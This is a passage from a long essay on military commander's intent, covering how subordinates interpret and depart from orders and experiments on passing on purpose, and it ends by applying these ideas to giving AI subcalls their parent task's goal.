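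American and British manuals state different versions of this rule. The U.S. Marine Corps makes it the subordinate's duty to understand the intent of the commander "at least two levels up". An older Marine Corps Gazette article, *Commanders Intent Defined*, gives this duty to every Marine. The U.S. Army's 1993 operations manual stated the rule from the commander's position, requiring that troops two levels below understand his intent. The 2019 manual keeps this requirement and adds that the intent should be easy for those troops to remember. It also requires each commander's intent to "nest" within the intent two levels above, meaning that the two must be consistent.

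The British Army's *Land Operations* required commanders to fit their plans within the intent of superiors at least two levels up, and to make sure that their own direction was "resourced two levels down". The second requirement covers supplies and troops, and appears to be a British addition. For example, a battalion commander who orders B Company to hold the bridge should first check that its platoons will have enough ammunition.

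Requiring subordinates to understand the intent of the commander two levels up covers the same relationship as requiring commanders to make their intent understood two levels down. In practice, the requirements differ in who is at fault when the intent isn't understood, the subordinate under the first and the commander under the second. Nesting, which requires an order to fit the higher plan, is a weaker requirement, because a battalion commander can write an order that fits the division's plan perfectly without telling anyone below him what that plan is.

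The rule also covers only the chain of command above a unit, not its neighbours. The British Army considered it equally important for subordinates to understand how their missions interact with others at their own level. B Company needs to know that someone is watching the ford, but it would not learn this from the brigade commander's intent.

A good subordinate who knows the wider plan can infer purposes that his superior has not written down. In April 1864, General Ulysses S. Grant wrote to William T. Sherman that he meant to work all parts of the Union army together. He told Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and left the method to him. Sherman replied six days later that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. Grant had not asked for this in the part of the letter that the U.S. Army reprints, so Sherman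 evidently inferred it from the wider plan.

### Formats from outside the manuals

In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein, who studied how soldiers and firefighters make decisions, proposed his own list of seven items for a statement of intent: the purpose of the task, a picture of the desired outcome, the sequence of steps, the rationale for the plan, the key decisions that may come up, the outcomes to avoid (which he called antigoals) and any constraints. He meant the list as a checklist and did not expect every statement to contain all seven.

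Klein therefore includes the method that the U.S. Army took out, but adds the reasoning behind it. For the bridge, the rationale might be that the ford is too deep for trucks, so the brigade has no other way across. A company commander who knows this also knows that the plan would change if trucks could use the ford. An antigoal might be that the enemy captures the bridge intact. The commander could not infer this from the purpose alone, because the brigade could be safely over the river at 18:00 with enemy tanks ten minutes behind it on the same road.

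American wildland firefighters have adopted the military device under the name of leader's intent. *Affect Them With Intent*, a short training page, defines the end state as how the leader would like things to look at the end, and says that crews who know the goal should be able to work out what to do even if the leader is absent. The page acknowledges its military source by referring readers to Shattuck's article. It leaves out the two-levels rule, which may not matter much because a fire crew often has fewer levels above it than an infantry platoon.

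Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, suggested a five-part briefing that a leader could deliver in under a minute. The leader describes the situation as he sees it, what he thinks the group should do, why, and what everyone should watch, then asks them to talk to him. At the bridge, the battalion commander might say that the enemy is about three hours away and the ford is too deep for trucks. He wants B Company to hold the bridge until 18:00 so that the brigade can cross, and to watch the water level, because the enemy may not need the bridge if the river falls. Then he would ask what he had missed.

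Weick's format has no separate place for limits, resources or the intent two levels up, so it would be a poor substitute for a written order to a company about to lose radio contact. But its last two parts, what to watch and a request for a reply, are hard to find in the doctrinal definitions of intent. A subordinate who knows what to watch has some idea of which facts the order depends on. The request for a reply gives him a chance to object while he and the commander are still together.

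## How a subordinate checks an order and when to depart from it

B Company's commander has his order and perhaps twenty minutes before he must brief his platoon leaders. The American, British, German and Australian armies teach broadly similar procedures for what he does next. He works out what the order requires and why, then tells the battalion commander how he has understood it. Once the operation begins, he keeps checking whether the order still makes sense. If it doesn't, he must decide whether to object, carry on or do something else.

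### Mission analysis

Officers call the first step mission analysis. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process*, an American handbook, places it after receipt of the mission and before the development of a course of action. This lets officers settle what the job is before deciding how to do it.

British officers plan with seven questions known as the combat estimate. Tom, the officer who writes in Wavell Room, describes it as a tool mainly for commanders in contact with the enemy. APM's *Understanding your project mission*, which recommends the method to civilian project managers, credits the Army with using it for missions of all sizes. The opening question is about the situation. Next comes "What have I been told to do and why?", which officers break into four smaller questions:

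- What does my superior intend, and what is my part in his plan?
- What are my tasks, including those he has only implied?
- What limits my freedom of action?
- Has the situation changed since he gave the order?

At the bridge, the intent is to get the whole brigade west of the river and fit to fight at dawn, and B Company's part is to keep the road bridge usable. Its stated task is to hold the bridge until 18:00. An implied task is probably to have demolition charges laid and ready, since the battalion commander has lent the company engineers and forbidden it to blow the bridge without permission. The limits are the one-kilometre radius and the rule about demolition. So far, the situation has not changed since the order was given.

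*Mission Analysis*, a training lesson from the United States Intelligence Center and Fort Huachuca, teaches American officers to start from the intent of the commanders two levels up, find all the required tasks and finish by "producing your own mission statement". *The Three Step Estimate*, a short planning guide, puts a clerical stage before this analysis, in which the commander copies the mission, timings and boundaries out of his superior's orders. This keeps the original wording in front of him while he interprets it.

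In the German version, as Sonnenberger explains, a commander studies his mission and his superior's intent to find one thing, his essential contribution to the superior's operation. German orders make this easier by giving each unit one purpose and as few tasks as possible. For B Company, the contribution would be something like "a crossing that vehicles can use until the brigade is across", which does not mention the road bridge.

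An Australian critic writing in The Forge, a Defence site for military education, complains that his army's planners now compile long lists of essential, specified and implied tasks, especially on courses, where longer lists are often thought better. He recalls that planners once took one essential task straight from the order and copied the superior's intent word for word. His complaint is plausible, because a company commander could list nine correct tasks and still not know which one the other eight are for.

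### The backbrief

In a backbrief, the subordinate tells his superior how he understands the order and how he will carry it out. Repeating the order word for word is not enough, because he could do that without understanding it.

Suppose B Company's commander says that he will hold the bridge until 18:00 and then pull his platoons out. The battalion commander may only now notice the misunderstanding. He meant 18:00 as an estimate and wants the company to stay if the column is late. The written order supports either reading. One sentence can clear this up at noon, but if the misunderstanding lasts until 18:00, it could strand a battalion.

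In his April 1864 letter, Grant also asked Sherman to submit his plan of operations as early as he could. Sherman's reply served as a written backbrief. He restated his part in his own words, to "knock" Johnston and damage the enemy's resources, and promised not to let side issues distract him from it. The U.S. Army reprints the exchange as evidence that Sherman had understood Grant. The Army also advises commanders to deliver their intent in person when they can, so that subordinates can immediately ask about anything unclear.

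Armies do not always use "backbrief" to mean the same conversation. In The Cove's *Mission Analysis*, a video for staff officers from the Australian Army's professional development site, the backbrief is the last of eight activities, and the commander responds with further guidance. The staff appear to be briefing their own commander. If so, the backbrief lets him check whether they have understood the mission, but it does not let the headquarters above him check whether he has.

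The backbrief is also the natural time to object. According to The Forge, a German subordinate may ask for clarification, different resources or other timings, and may even question the objective. The reasoning is that a superior cannot fairly hold subordinates responsible for tasks they had no right to question. When the discussion is over, the subordinate owes the task his best efforts.

B Company's commander might point out that the only hill overlooking the bridge is 1,500 metres away, outside his limit. The battalion commander can check with the artillery and extend the limit, or explain why he won't. Nobody has moved yet, so a change takes only a few minutes.

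A junior officer may still keep quiet. The Forge recommends borrowing from crew resource management, the training that airlines and air forces use to reduce human error by improving how cockpit crews communicate and make decisions. It argues that training alone is unlikely to be enough, and that the likely result is that "rank, not logic, wins" unless the law gives subordinates a formal way to challenge a superior.

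Even a frank backbrief can only draw on what the commander and subordinate know at the time. If the river unexpectedly falls by half a metre in the afternoon, neither of them could have discussed it at noon.

### Checking again once the operation has begun

The Australian Army teaches a shortened planning process for when enemy contact or another incident during an operation needs an immediate response. As The Cove describes it, the process reduces mission analysis to four questions. The commander asks again what his superior wants him to do and why, then whether the incident affects the task and whether he can still achieve it. He can do this quickly because he relies on his earlier analysis.

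Sonnenberger describes a test from German practice in which the subordinate asks whether the commander would have given the same mission if he had known how things would develop. This is more useful than asking only whether the situation has changed, because something always has, such as a truck breaking down or the enemy arriving an hour early. The commander would still have given the mission if he had known about the truck, but not if he had known that a bridge would be destroyed. A subordinate has to know the purpose of the mission to apply the test.

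Such a check should turn up what an earlier American manual, FM 6-0, called "exceptional information", which would have answered one of the commander's critical questions if he had foreseen the need to ask it. Staffs and subordinate commanders were supposed to look for it. Sonnenberger notes that the Army's 2012 manual on mission command no longer used the term, but the idea is still useful. News that a ford has become shallow enough for trucks, for example, is exceptional information.

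### The rules on departure

Under the German rules, as Sonnenberger sets them out, a subordinate may always choose his own method. He may depart from the mission itself only if the conditions or assumptions behind it no longer exist (a *grundlegende Lageänderung*, or fundamental change of situation), he has to act quickly, and he cannot get or wait for his superior's decision. Even then, he must follow his superior's intent, report what he has done as soon as possible, and take responsibility for it.

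Sonnenberger's other justification is a higher responsibility, which can take a subordinate outside even the intent. Again, the subordinate must have no time to ask. He may see an opportunity that his superior never imagined, or his attack may have become so hopeless that continuing would lose lives out of all proportion to anything it could contribute, or leave the unit unable to fight as a unit. German doctrine does not spell out the case of the hopeless attack. Sonnenberger presents it as a logical extension of the rule about changed situations, so it has less authority. He treats illegal orders separately, because a German soldier must refuse an order to commit a crime whatever the tactical situation.

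The Prussian drill regulations of 1906 required a subordinate to disobey or alter an order if events had made it outdated. He also had to report this to his superior and take full responsibility. The regulations warned officers against arbitrary decisions and against letting a know-it-all manner replace obedience.

Much of the German licence to depart from orders therefore applies only when a broken radio or a very short deadline prevents an officer from reaching his superior in time. An officer who can reach his superior may object as strongly as he likes, but he may not abandon the mission on his own authority. A subcall can normally reach its parent at once, so the German rule, applied literally, would let it object freely but give it hardly any freedom to depart from its orders.

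Disciplined initiative, the American equivalent, is the duty to act within the commander's intent when the orders no longer fit the situation. The U.S. Army expects subordinates to follow the plan until they realise it is no longer suitable, perhaps because of a new threat or a "golden opportunity". They must then consider whether a different action would further the higher commander's intent, and whether its benefits outweigh the risk of disrupting the coordination of the whole operation.

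Whether a subordinate asks before departing from an order depends on urgency. If there is time, he describes the new situation to his commander and recommends a course of action, so that the commander can work out what it means for everyone else. If he cannot get through, or the opportunity will vanish, he must act. If he is unsure which applies, the Army wants him to act, provided he stays within the intent. *Land Operations*, a withdrawn UK Ministry of Defence manual, gives the usual argument for this preference, which is that a perfect plan carried out too late will often fail where an imperfect one carried out in time would succeed.

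An American arrangement falls halfway between asking permission and acting alone. Where possible, subordinates report what they intend to do, then do it unless the commander forbids it. The commander keeps a veto without having to answer every message. But if he doesn't reply, he may agree or he may never have received the report.

An article in The Forge argues that Australia adopted mission command without the licence to depart from orders. The Australian forces borrowed it in the 1990s, through American and British advocates, and placed it within the existing legal duty to follow lawful orders. A subordinate can choose how to carry out his task but cannot vary or ignore the order. The article concludes that few Australians really practise Auftragstaktik.

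Donald Vandergriff, a retired American officer, makes a similar charge against his own army. He thinks the U.S. Army copied the German wording but never made it work in practice. The key term in his *How the Germans Defined Auftragstaktik* (2018) is *Selbständigkeit*, literally "independence", which he uses for a leader's freedom to change his own order in line with the higher commander's intent.

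At least on paper, the criticism fits Australia better than the United States, because the current American manual requires subordinates to depart from unsuitable orders. The Forge also describes the German right to ignore guidance as broader than Sonnenberger does, leaving out the conditions about urgency and lost contact. Still, the Australian complaint identifies a real gap, because a soldier who has learned to ask whether an incident affects his task also needs to know what he may do if it does.

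### The bridge order, checked twice

Suppose C Company is watching a ford two kilometres upstream of the road bridge, and the brigade has been crossing the bridge since noon.

At 15:00 a military police sergeant tells B Company's commander that the rest of the brigade has crossed by a railway bridge to the north. The road has been empty for an hour, which is consistent with the sergeant's report. The company commander can still carry out the task, but the reason for it seems to be gone, and the battalion commander very likely wouldn't have given him this mission had he known the brigade would cross elsewhere.

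But there is no hurry, because the enemy has not arrived. The company commander radios battalion with what he heard and from whom, says that the road has been empty since 14:00, and asks whether he may leave. The battalion commander decides whether the company leaves and whether to blow the bridge, because he can find out if anyone is still east of the river. Meanwhile the company commander can decide on his own to get his men ready to move and have the engineers check the charges.

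If the radio is dead, he should probably stay. Waiting does very little harm until the enemy appears, while leaving early could strand a battalion that the sergeant knew nothing about. If the enemy then attacks in strength at 17:00, he can pull back to the west bank and cover the bridge from there, still within his kilometre. That keeps the company fit for the morning, as the brigade commander wants.

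The demolition is a harder decision because he has no permission to blow the bridge, although the reason for that restriction seems to have gone. With enemy tanks approaching and nobody answering the radio, the German rule would probably allow him to fire the charges and report it afterwards. Whether he should do so depends on whether the sergeant was right. Because he cannot undo the demolition, he should want better evidence for it than for any of his other decisions.

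**The bridge is destroyed but the ford is open.** At 14:10 enemy shells bring down the bridge with half the brigade still to cross. The river has been falling, and trucks can now get through the ford. This time the task has become impossible and the purpose is more pressing than ever. A company commander who knew only the task might report that he had failed, and wait. This one sends a message:

> The bridge was destroyed at 14:10 and can't be repaired today. The ford upstream is now passable for trucks. I am halting traffic on the east bank. I intend to move two platoons to the ford at 14:30 and send vehicles there, unless you order otherwise.

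The battalion commander decides which company holds the ford and whether B Company may go beyond its assigned kilometre. Brigade headquarters decides where to send the vehicles still on the road. The company commander can decide, without asking anyone, how to stop trucks driving towards the gap where the bridge was.

Without a radio, he meets every German condition for departing from the mission. The situation has changed fundamentally, he cannot wait, and he knows the intent. But he still does not know why he was to stay within a kilometre of the bridge. He could lead two platoons and a column of trucks into the brigade's own artillery fire, and C Company, which is not expecting him, might also open fire. He knows from the purpose that the ford is worth reaching, but to get there safely he also needs to know what his neighbours are doing. He would do well to send an officer ahead to C Company,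 which may know about the artillery and will at least learn that he is coming.

### Alvensleben and Kluck

A subordinate who is allowed to act before orders arrive may still wait for them. On the night of 2 July 1866, Moltke learned that the Austrian army was at Königgrätz, in Bohemia. He decided that one Prussian army would hold the Austrians from the front while another attacked their right flank. The corps commander Albert von Bonin received a letter allowing him to advance before his direct superior sent orders. He waited for the orders anyway, and hours passed before the advance began at 09:30.

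General Constantin von Alvensleben, with the 1st Guards Division, marched without waiting and relieved Prussian troops who, by about noon, were close to defeat in a wood called the Swiepwald. The king gave him Prussia's highest decoration for bravery. According to the General Staff's official account, he had marched to the sound of the guns, as a good Prussian officer should.

According to a biography of Alvensleben that Sonnenberger cites in a footnote, Alvensleben's division commander had just ordered him to take up a defensive position and advance no further. General Eduard von Fransecky, who commanded the neighbouring 7th Division, then asked him for help. Alvensleben therefore knew who was in trouble and that they wanted him to come, which he could not have learned from the sound of the guns alone.

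In September 1914 General Alexander von Kluck, who commanded the German First Army on the right of the advance through France, also acted on his own judgment. The chief of staff at supreme command was Moltke's nephew, also called Helmuth von Moltke. His headquarters in Luxembourg, far behind the armies, received no word from the First or Second Army on 1 or 2 September. On the evening of the 2nd, the younger Moltke decided that the Second Army should envelop the French while Kluck followed to protect its flank. Kluck had meanwhile decided to turn and attack the western flank of the French Fifth Army himself.

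He told headquarters and the neighbouring armies on 4 September. By turning, he had blocked the Second Army's advance and exposed the whole German movement to an attack from Paris. The French attack reached the corps guarding his flank on the 5th. French and British forces then pushed into the gaps between the German armies, and on the 9th the Germans broke off the battle and withdrew.

Kluck understood the general purpose, which was to outflank the French. His chief of staff had taken part in a 1905 exercise in which the same manoeuvre succeeded. But Kluck lacked an up-to-date picture of the armies beside him and of Moltke's latest plan. He was only partly to blame. Sonnenberger describes army commanders on that wing who repeatedly had to balance their own advance against the joint one without the information they needed.

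Vandergriff quotes Captain Adolf von Schell, a German exchange officer at the U.S. Army's infantry school in the 1930s, making the familiar argument that only the commander on the ground can judge conditions correctly. Kluck fits this argument poorly, because he was on the ground and could see an opportunity in front of him, but the danger lay to either side.

The same habits did less damage in East Prussia a few weeks earlier. General Hermann von François had orders to defend Königsberg with his corps. Instead, he attacked the Russians at the border without telling the army commander, who found out when the corps's artillery asked for more ammunition. François won the battle and nobody punished him. Whether he served the larger aim is unclear, since the German plan was to draw the two Russian armies deep into the province and beat them separately. Sonnenberger leaves open whether François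 had thought about that, but points out that the German Eighth Army was operating independently in the east, while the armies in the west had to coordinate their movements.

How much a subordinate needs to know about neighbouring units also depends on the kind of operation. In July 1943 high winds scattered some 3,400 American paratroopers across Sicily, far from their drop zones. They were meant to form a buffer ahead of the Allied landing. Small groups cut telephone lines, set up roadblocks and attacked any enemy positions they found, often without knowing where the other groups were. According to the U.S. Army, the most exaggerated German reports put their strength at ten times the real number. The Army is recounting a celebrated episode in its own history, so its account is probably flattering. But it makes sense that knowing the purpose was nearly enough here, because almost any attack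 behind the beaches would help and the groups were unlikely to get in one another's way.

The result of a battle is a poor test of whether an officer was right to depart from his orders. The Prussian General Staff partly recognized this when it held up as an example Prince Friedrich Karl's decision in February 1864 to attack the fortified Danish town of Missunde a day early. The attack failed with nearly 200 casualties, and Moltke had thought a river crossing there very difficult, but the staff praised the prince for reading the situation correctly and showing an enterprising spirit. Such praise protects officers from being judged in hindsight, but it may also have taught them to value boldness for its own sake. By 1906 the General Staff's chief historian was putting more weight on keeping in touch with other units.

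Information about neighbours does not help if a commander ignores it. On 3 August 1870 General Karl von Steinmetz, commanding the Prussian First Army, received an order stating where the Second Army was to concentrate and that the two armies were to fight together. He moved straight at the French at Spicheren. His advance blocked roads reserved for the Second Army, cut its main body off from its leading units and spoiled the plan to encircle the French near the border. Moltke responded by reserving the allocation of roads between armies for the royal headquarters, but he still wanted army commanders to choose how they carried out their orders. The battalion commander at the bridge likewise kept the decision about demolition for himself.

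## How much of the purpose gets through between people

In the bridge example, B Company's commander always understands what his superiors want. Lawrence Shattuck, an American officer, tested whether real company commanders do, and reported the results with David Woods of Ohio State University in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (2000). The paper compares armies with nuclear power stations and air traffic control, where supervisors also work through people at a distance. Plans often fail in such places. In an earlier field study by Woods and two colleagues, of technicians using an expert system, the correct solution departed from the planned procedure in 78 per cent of cases.

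In most of these systems, people have to infer the supervisor's intent from the procedures. Army commanders state their intent outright, so their subordinates ought to understand it more easily.

### Four battalions and 32 decisions

Shattuck studied two armoured battalions, a mechanised infantry battalion and a cavalry squadron from the U.S. Army. Each commander received a brigade order, based on a real training scenario, to defend an area and be ready to counter-attack. He and his staff had a week to write the battalion's order, including a statement of intent. His four company commanders had another week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to him. They thought the exercise was simply practice in writing orders.

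An investigator read all the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could no longer carry out their tasks but could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted, as B Company could still use the ford after losing its bridge. In the other, the companies finished their tasks more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. The researchers judged that the battalion commander's intent statement contained enough information to guide the decision in both cases.

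Each battalion commander said what he expected his company commanders to do. The company commanders then responded to the reports while thinking aloud on video. The battalion commander watched the recordings and judged whether each decision matched his intent. Former battalion commanders also watched as neutral observers.

Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, making 32 decisions in all, and their battalion commanders accepted 17 of them (53 per cent). Shattuck and Woods thought this count was too generous. In three of the 17 cases, the company commander rightly stayed where he was, but only because he had misread the information. In another three, he chose something substantially different from what the battalion commander had described, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". Without these six, 11 decisions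 matched (34 per cent).

The three lucky decisions should clearly not count, since an officer who has misread the situation will not always be lucky. Whether to exclude the three lenient ones is less clear. Under mission command, a subordinate has to serve his superior's purpose, which he may be able to do in several ways. The superior is a fairly good judge of whether he has, though he may be reluctant to mark down his own officers. Removing only the lucky decisions leaves 14 of 32, or 44 per cent, which may be the fairest figure.

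The investigator wrote the reports so that the plan would no longer fit the situation, and all three figures describe that case. They do not mean that company commanders misunderstand half of their orders. When everything goes to plan, nobody needs to consult the intent, so a misunderstanding of it can go unnoticed.

### Where the commanders went wrong

The company commanders who matched their superior's intent first worked out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to procedures and to the intent statement in the battalion order, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring companies before acting.

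The unsuccessful ones generally did not mention the intent statement. Many also made other mistakes:

- One decided to move his company when there was no time to do it, so the enemy would have caught it in the flank on the way.
- A few refused to act until they had more information.
- Some had information about the enemy but did not use it.
- Some kept to their assigned mission after a major event next to them had put the battalion's larger aim in danger.
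- In some cases the company commander and battalion commander meant different things by a military term such as "delay".

Only some of these are failures to pass on a purpose. An officer who didn't know how long it takes to move a company would have got that decision wrong even if he had understood the battalion commander perfectly. The 53 per cent therefore reflects tactical skill as well as communication.

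Woods had seen a similar mixture in nuclear power plants. Some operators kept following a procedure after circumstances had changed, while others changed the procedure without the knowledge or guidance to adapt it well. A statement of purpose might help the first group. The second group also needs to know what is happening elsewhere in the system, which General von Kluck did not know in 1914.

Shattuck and Woods put part of the blame on the intent statements, whose sections on method were often very specific and laid out a single route from the starting position to the end state. More detail about that route did not help a company commander who met an unexpected obstacle on it. Shattuck and Woods would prefer a statement that sets a range of acceptable solutions and lets the subordinate find his own within it. This only weakly supports the people who want the method left out of the intent,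 because the experiment did not compare statements with and without a method section.

The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between a week and 21 months, and those who had served longer did not appear to do any better. This is some evidence against the view that long acquaintance lets a commander keep his intent short. But with only sixteen officers, the study could have missed a fairly large effect. Time in the same battalion may also be a poor measure of acquaintance, since an American captain could easily serve 21 months without the long tactical discussions that Nelsen describes among German officers.

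The small sample also makes the main result uncertain. If the 32 decisions were independent, a conventional 95 per cent confidence interval around 53 per cent would run from about 36 to 69 per cent. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because each officer made two decisions and four officers shared each battalion commander, so the decisions were not independent.

A bigger weakness is that every company commander received an intent statement. Without a group that received only tasks, nobody can tell how much the statements helped. Commanders with no statement might have matched the battalion commander in 20 per cent of cases, or in 50. The successful officers did refer to the intent more often, but they may have been better officers who read the whole order carefully.

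### Three links in a row

Shattuck measured one link, from battalion commander to company commander. A brigade commander's purpose has to pass through three links to reach a platoon leader, because the battalion and company commanders are in between. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each link succeeds 53 per cent of the time and that the links succeed or fail independently. The chance that all three succeed is then:

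> 0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 ≈ 0.15

About 15 per cent of chains would be intact, or about 4 per cent with the stricter figure of 34 per cent per link. For half of the chains to stay intact, each link would have to succeed almost 80 per cent of the time.

Real links are unlikely to be independent. A clear brigade order makes things easier for everyone below, so successes would tend to occur in the same chains. More than 15 per cent of chains would then stay intact, but if each link succeeds 53 per cent of the time, the share could not exceed 53 per cent.

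The calculation also leaves out the chance that someone further down will correct a mistake, as the two-levels rule allows a platoon leader to do.

Many of Shattuck's company commanders decided on something their battalion commander did not want, even though they had his purpose in his own words. Copying the purpose word for word down the hierarchy would keep each level from rewording it, but might not prevent such decisions.

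### Training with "what if" questions

These company commanders had also given a backbrief, the usual remedy for misunderstanding, but it was not enough. A subordinate can explain his plan correctly without showing what he would do if it failed. Shattuck and Woods suggest that supervisors check understanding by asking about hypothetical situations. Shattuck also proposed using his experiment as a training exercise. A commander and his subordinates would respond separately to the same situation reports, then watch the recordings together and discuss where their responses differed.

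The U.S. Army later tried a simpler exercise that needs no video. *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014) describes a folding card that fits in a trouser pocket. The leader uses it to sketch a scenario and write "what if" questions. He then asks his subordinates what they would do and why, and tells them how their answers compare with what he would want. The exercise is meant to bring out implicit intent, the expectations and limits that a commander has in mind but does not write down.

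In the sample scenario, a soldier whose unit is in Afghanistan is having trouble in his marriage. Another soldier comes back from leave, says he saw the man's wife flirting with several men in a bar, and wants to know whether to tell the husband. The commander's stated intent, "Mission first. People always", does not settle the matter. The leader can then ask what would change if the husband were about to go on leave himself.

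The researchers tested the exercise on 166 soldiers in 49 teams at three locations. Some were captains on a course, whom the researchers grouped at random, choosing each group's leader at random too. Others came from operational units and worked with their usual teams where possible. The teams spent about 25 minutes learning to use the card, then 45 to 75 minutes discussing one tactical and one social scenario.

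Before and after the discussion, the soldiers filled in questionnaires with five-point scales, which measured how well the team held together, socially and in its work, and how closely the subordinates' answers matched their leader's. All the measures rose by a statistically significant amount. Seventy per cent of the soldiers said they had learned something about the leader's intent. Their ratings of the exercise were lukewarm, averaging 3.67 for satisfaction and 3.73 for usefulness. Those who felt they had learned about the leader's intent tended to like it more.

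The training therefore improved attitudes and brought subordinates' questionnaire answers closer to their leader's. Nobody gave the soldiers an order and then changed the situation, as Shattuck had done, to test whether the training improved their decisions.

The study also had no control group. An hour of ordinary planning might have raised the scores as much as the card did, because a captain who has just met his leader knows almost nothing about him and would probably learn something from an hour's conversation on any subject. Still, the exercise takes little time, and it makes people discuss the cases in which an intent statement is supposed to be useful. However, 30 per cent of the soldiers did not report learning anything about their leader's intent, even though the session was devoted to it.

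### Telling workers what the work is for

Armies state the purpose mainly to inform subordinates, but knowing it may also make people more willing to do the work. Dana Chandler and Adam Kapelner tested this in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012) on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. They hired 2,471 workers in the United States and India to mark cells in medical images. The workers did not know they were in an experiment.

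The researchers divided them at random into three groups. They thanked the first group, told them that they were marking tumour cells and explained that medical researchers had more images than they could label. They told the second group only to mark "objects of interest". The third group received the same instructions as the second, plus a warning that nobody would keep their work. All three groups did the same task for the same pay, which started at 10 cents for the first image and fell by a cent with each further image to a minimum of 2 cents.

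| | Told the purpose | Not told | Told the work would be discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Completed five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |

Knowing the purpose increased participation modestly and the amount of work done by more. Workers who knew it were about 23 per cent more likely than those given no purpose to complete at least five images, by which time the pay had fallen to 6 cents. Both increases were statistically significant.

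Telling workers the purpose hardly changed the quality of their work. Chandler and Kapelner counted a cell as accurately marked if the worker clicked within two pixels of its centre. After adjusting for country, they found that accuracy rose by only 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. American workers improved by 3.9 points, but this was significant only when the researchers also controlled for factors such as age and the particular image. Indian workers did not improve. Telling workers that their work would be discarded had a clearer effect, lowering accuracy by 7.2 points.

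The accuracy figures cover only people who completed at least one image, and knowing the purpose may have persuaded some less careful workers to stay. The experiment also combined the purpose with thanks and a good cause, so it cannot show that the purpose alone made people work longer. Telling them that the images were for a parking company might have had no effect. But some workers in the second group guessed what they were looking at. One assumed the objects were cells and wrote that this made the task "kind of interesting". Such guesses would make the measured effect smaller than the real one.

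The purpose motivated these workers but gave them little information they could use. The instructions already explained how to mark a cell, and knowing that it might be cancerous did not help anyone find its centre. To test whether knowing the purpose gives workers useful information, the researchers would have had to include a problem the instructions did not cover, such as an image with no cells, and see who reported it.

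This kind of motivation may matter to an organisation such as Ought when it uses human workers, who can lose interest or leave. It is much less relevant to an AI subcall, which does not have to decide whether a fifth image is worth doing for 6 cents.

### When an explanation narrows the search

An explanation can also mislead the person who receives it. In an experiment published in 2019, researchers in Lille asked French students to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by sliding a weight in or out on each of its four spokes. The students worked in chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and the next student saw the settings and results of the last two. In 14 chains they passed on only the settings and results, and in another 14 they also wrote a short theory of what made the wheel faster.

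In the chains without theories, the average speed rose from about 124 metres an hour at the end of the first student's turn to about 146 at the end of the fifth's. The maximum was about 154. But the later students didn't understand the wheel any better. When the researchers showed students ten pairs of wheels and asked which of each pair would be faster, the first students in the chains averaged 4.6 correct answers and the last averaged 4.5.

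Passing on a theory made no noticeable difference to how quickly the wheels improved, but it did affect what people tried. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the hub and whether an uneven arrangement gives the wheel a better start. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both factors. Another 15 received a theory about the distance from the hub, 17 received one about the uneven arrangement, and 18 received one that was irrelevant.

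Students who had read about keeping the weights close to the hub mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better on test questions about that factor and worse on questions about uneven weights. Students with the other partial theory showed the reverse pattern. Students without a theory tried a wider range of wheels and did about equally well on both kinds of question.

Students' understanding was probably narrower because they had searched more narrowly. Some students who had inherited no theory happened to build only balanced wheels, and their test results were lopsided in the same way. With two factors, better understanding of one roughly offset worse understanding of the other, so the theories did little harm overall. In a problem with ten factors, a theory about one could leave people ignorant of the other nine. These comparisons came from exploratory analysis of fairly small groups,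 so they need repeating.

Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) later repeated part of the work with 90 people in Gothenburg, in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. They found the same general trends as in Lille but interpreted them differently. In their view, the experiment records what people do but cannot show how they think, so it is poor evidence that technology can improve without causal understanding. They also report that an earlier repetition in Lyon led its researchers to stress individual technical reasoning. Because all three Gothenburg groups passed on written theories, Högberg and colleagues could not check whether inheriting a theory narrows the search.

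The theories were about how to make the wheel go faster, not about the purpose, which everyone knew. They were closer to the method in a military order, or to the rationale that Klein wanted commanders to include. The Lille result is therefore a warning about partial explanations of method. A purpose statement that described only part of what the parent wanted could cause similar trouble, but the experiment did not test that.

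*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues, in reply to the Lille experiment, that people may also need an explanation more when conditions change. Someone who copies a technique without understanding it may keep succeeding while the situation stays the same, but will struggle to adapt it if the materials run out or the task changes. The paper borrows an example from Plato, in which a traveller who knows which road leads to Larissa is better off if he also knows why it is the right road.

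Neither the wheel nor the cell images changed during the experiments, so people could do well without knowing the reasons. Shattuck did change the situation, but he gave everyone an intent statement. A better test would give the purpose to only half the subordinates, then change the situation and compare their decisions.

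## Giving a subcall the parent's goal

A city wants to know whether diesel or electric buses would cost it less over ten years. A model call splits the question up, and one of its subcalls receives this message:

> What is the list price of a 12-metre electric bus?

The message leaves out the diesel buses, the ten years and the city. Ought's *Asking subquestions*, a chapter of a programming tutorial, contains a prompt designed to produce questions like this by having a model break a question into two to five self-contained subquestions. When Ought tried it on the question of how creatine affects cognition, the model's list included "What is cognition?", which a worker could answer with an essay on the philosophy of mind, and "How does creatine affect cognition?", which restates the original question.

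*Hierarchical planning*, an essay about agents that plan at several levels of detail, describes how a purpose can get lost between levels. For someone who needs groceries, going to the shop is an action in a larger plan. When they work out how to get there, it becomes the goal of a smaller plan about shoes, a coat and a bike, which doesn't include the groceries. The essay's planner can tolerate this because it returns to its top-level goal and replans after every action in the world. A subcall given only a question can't do the same, because it doesn't have the top-level goal.

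### A message modelled on an order

Developers have found that very short instructions to subagents cause problems. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead model that divides a research question among subagents. At first the lead model could send instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

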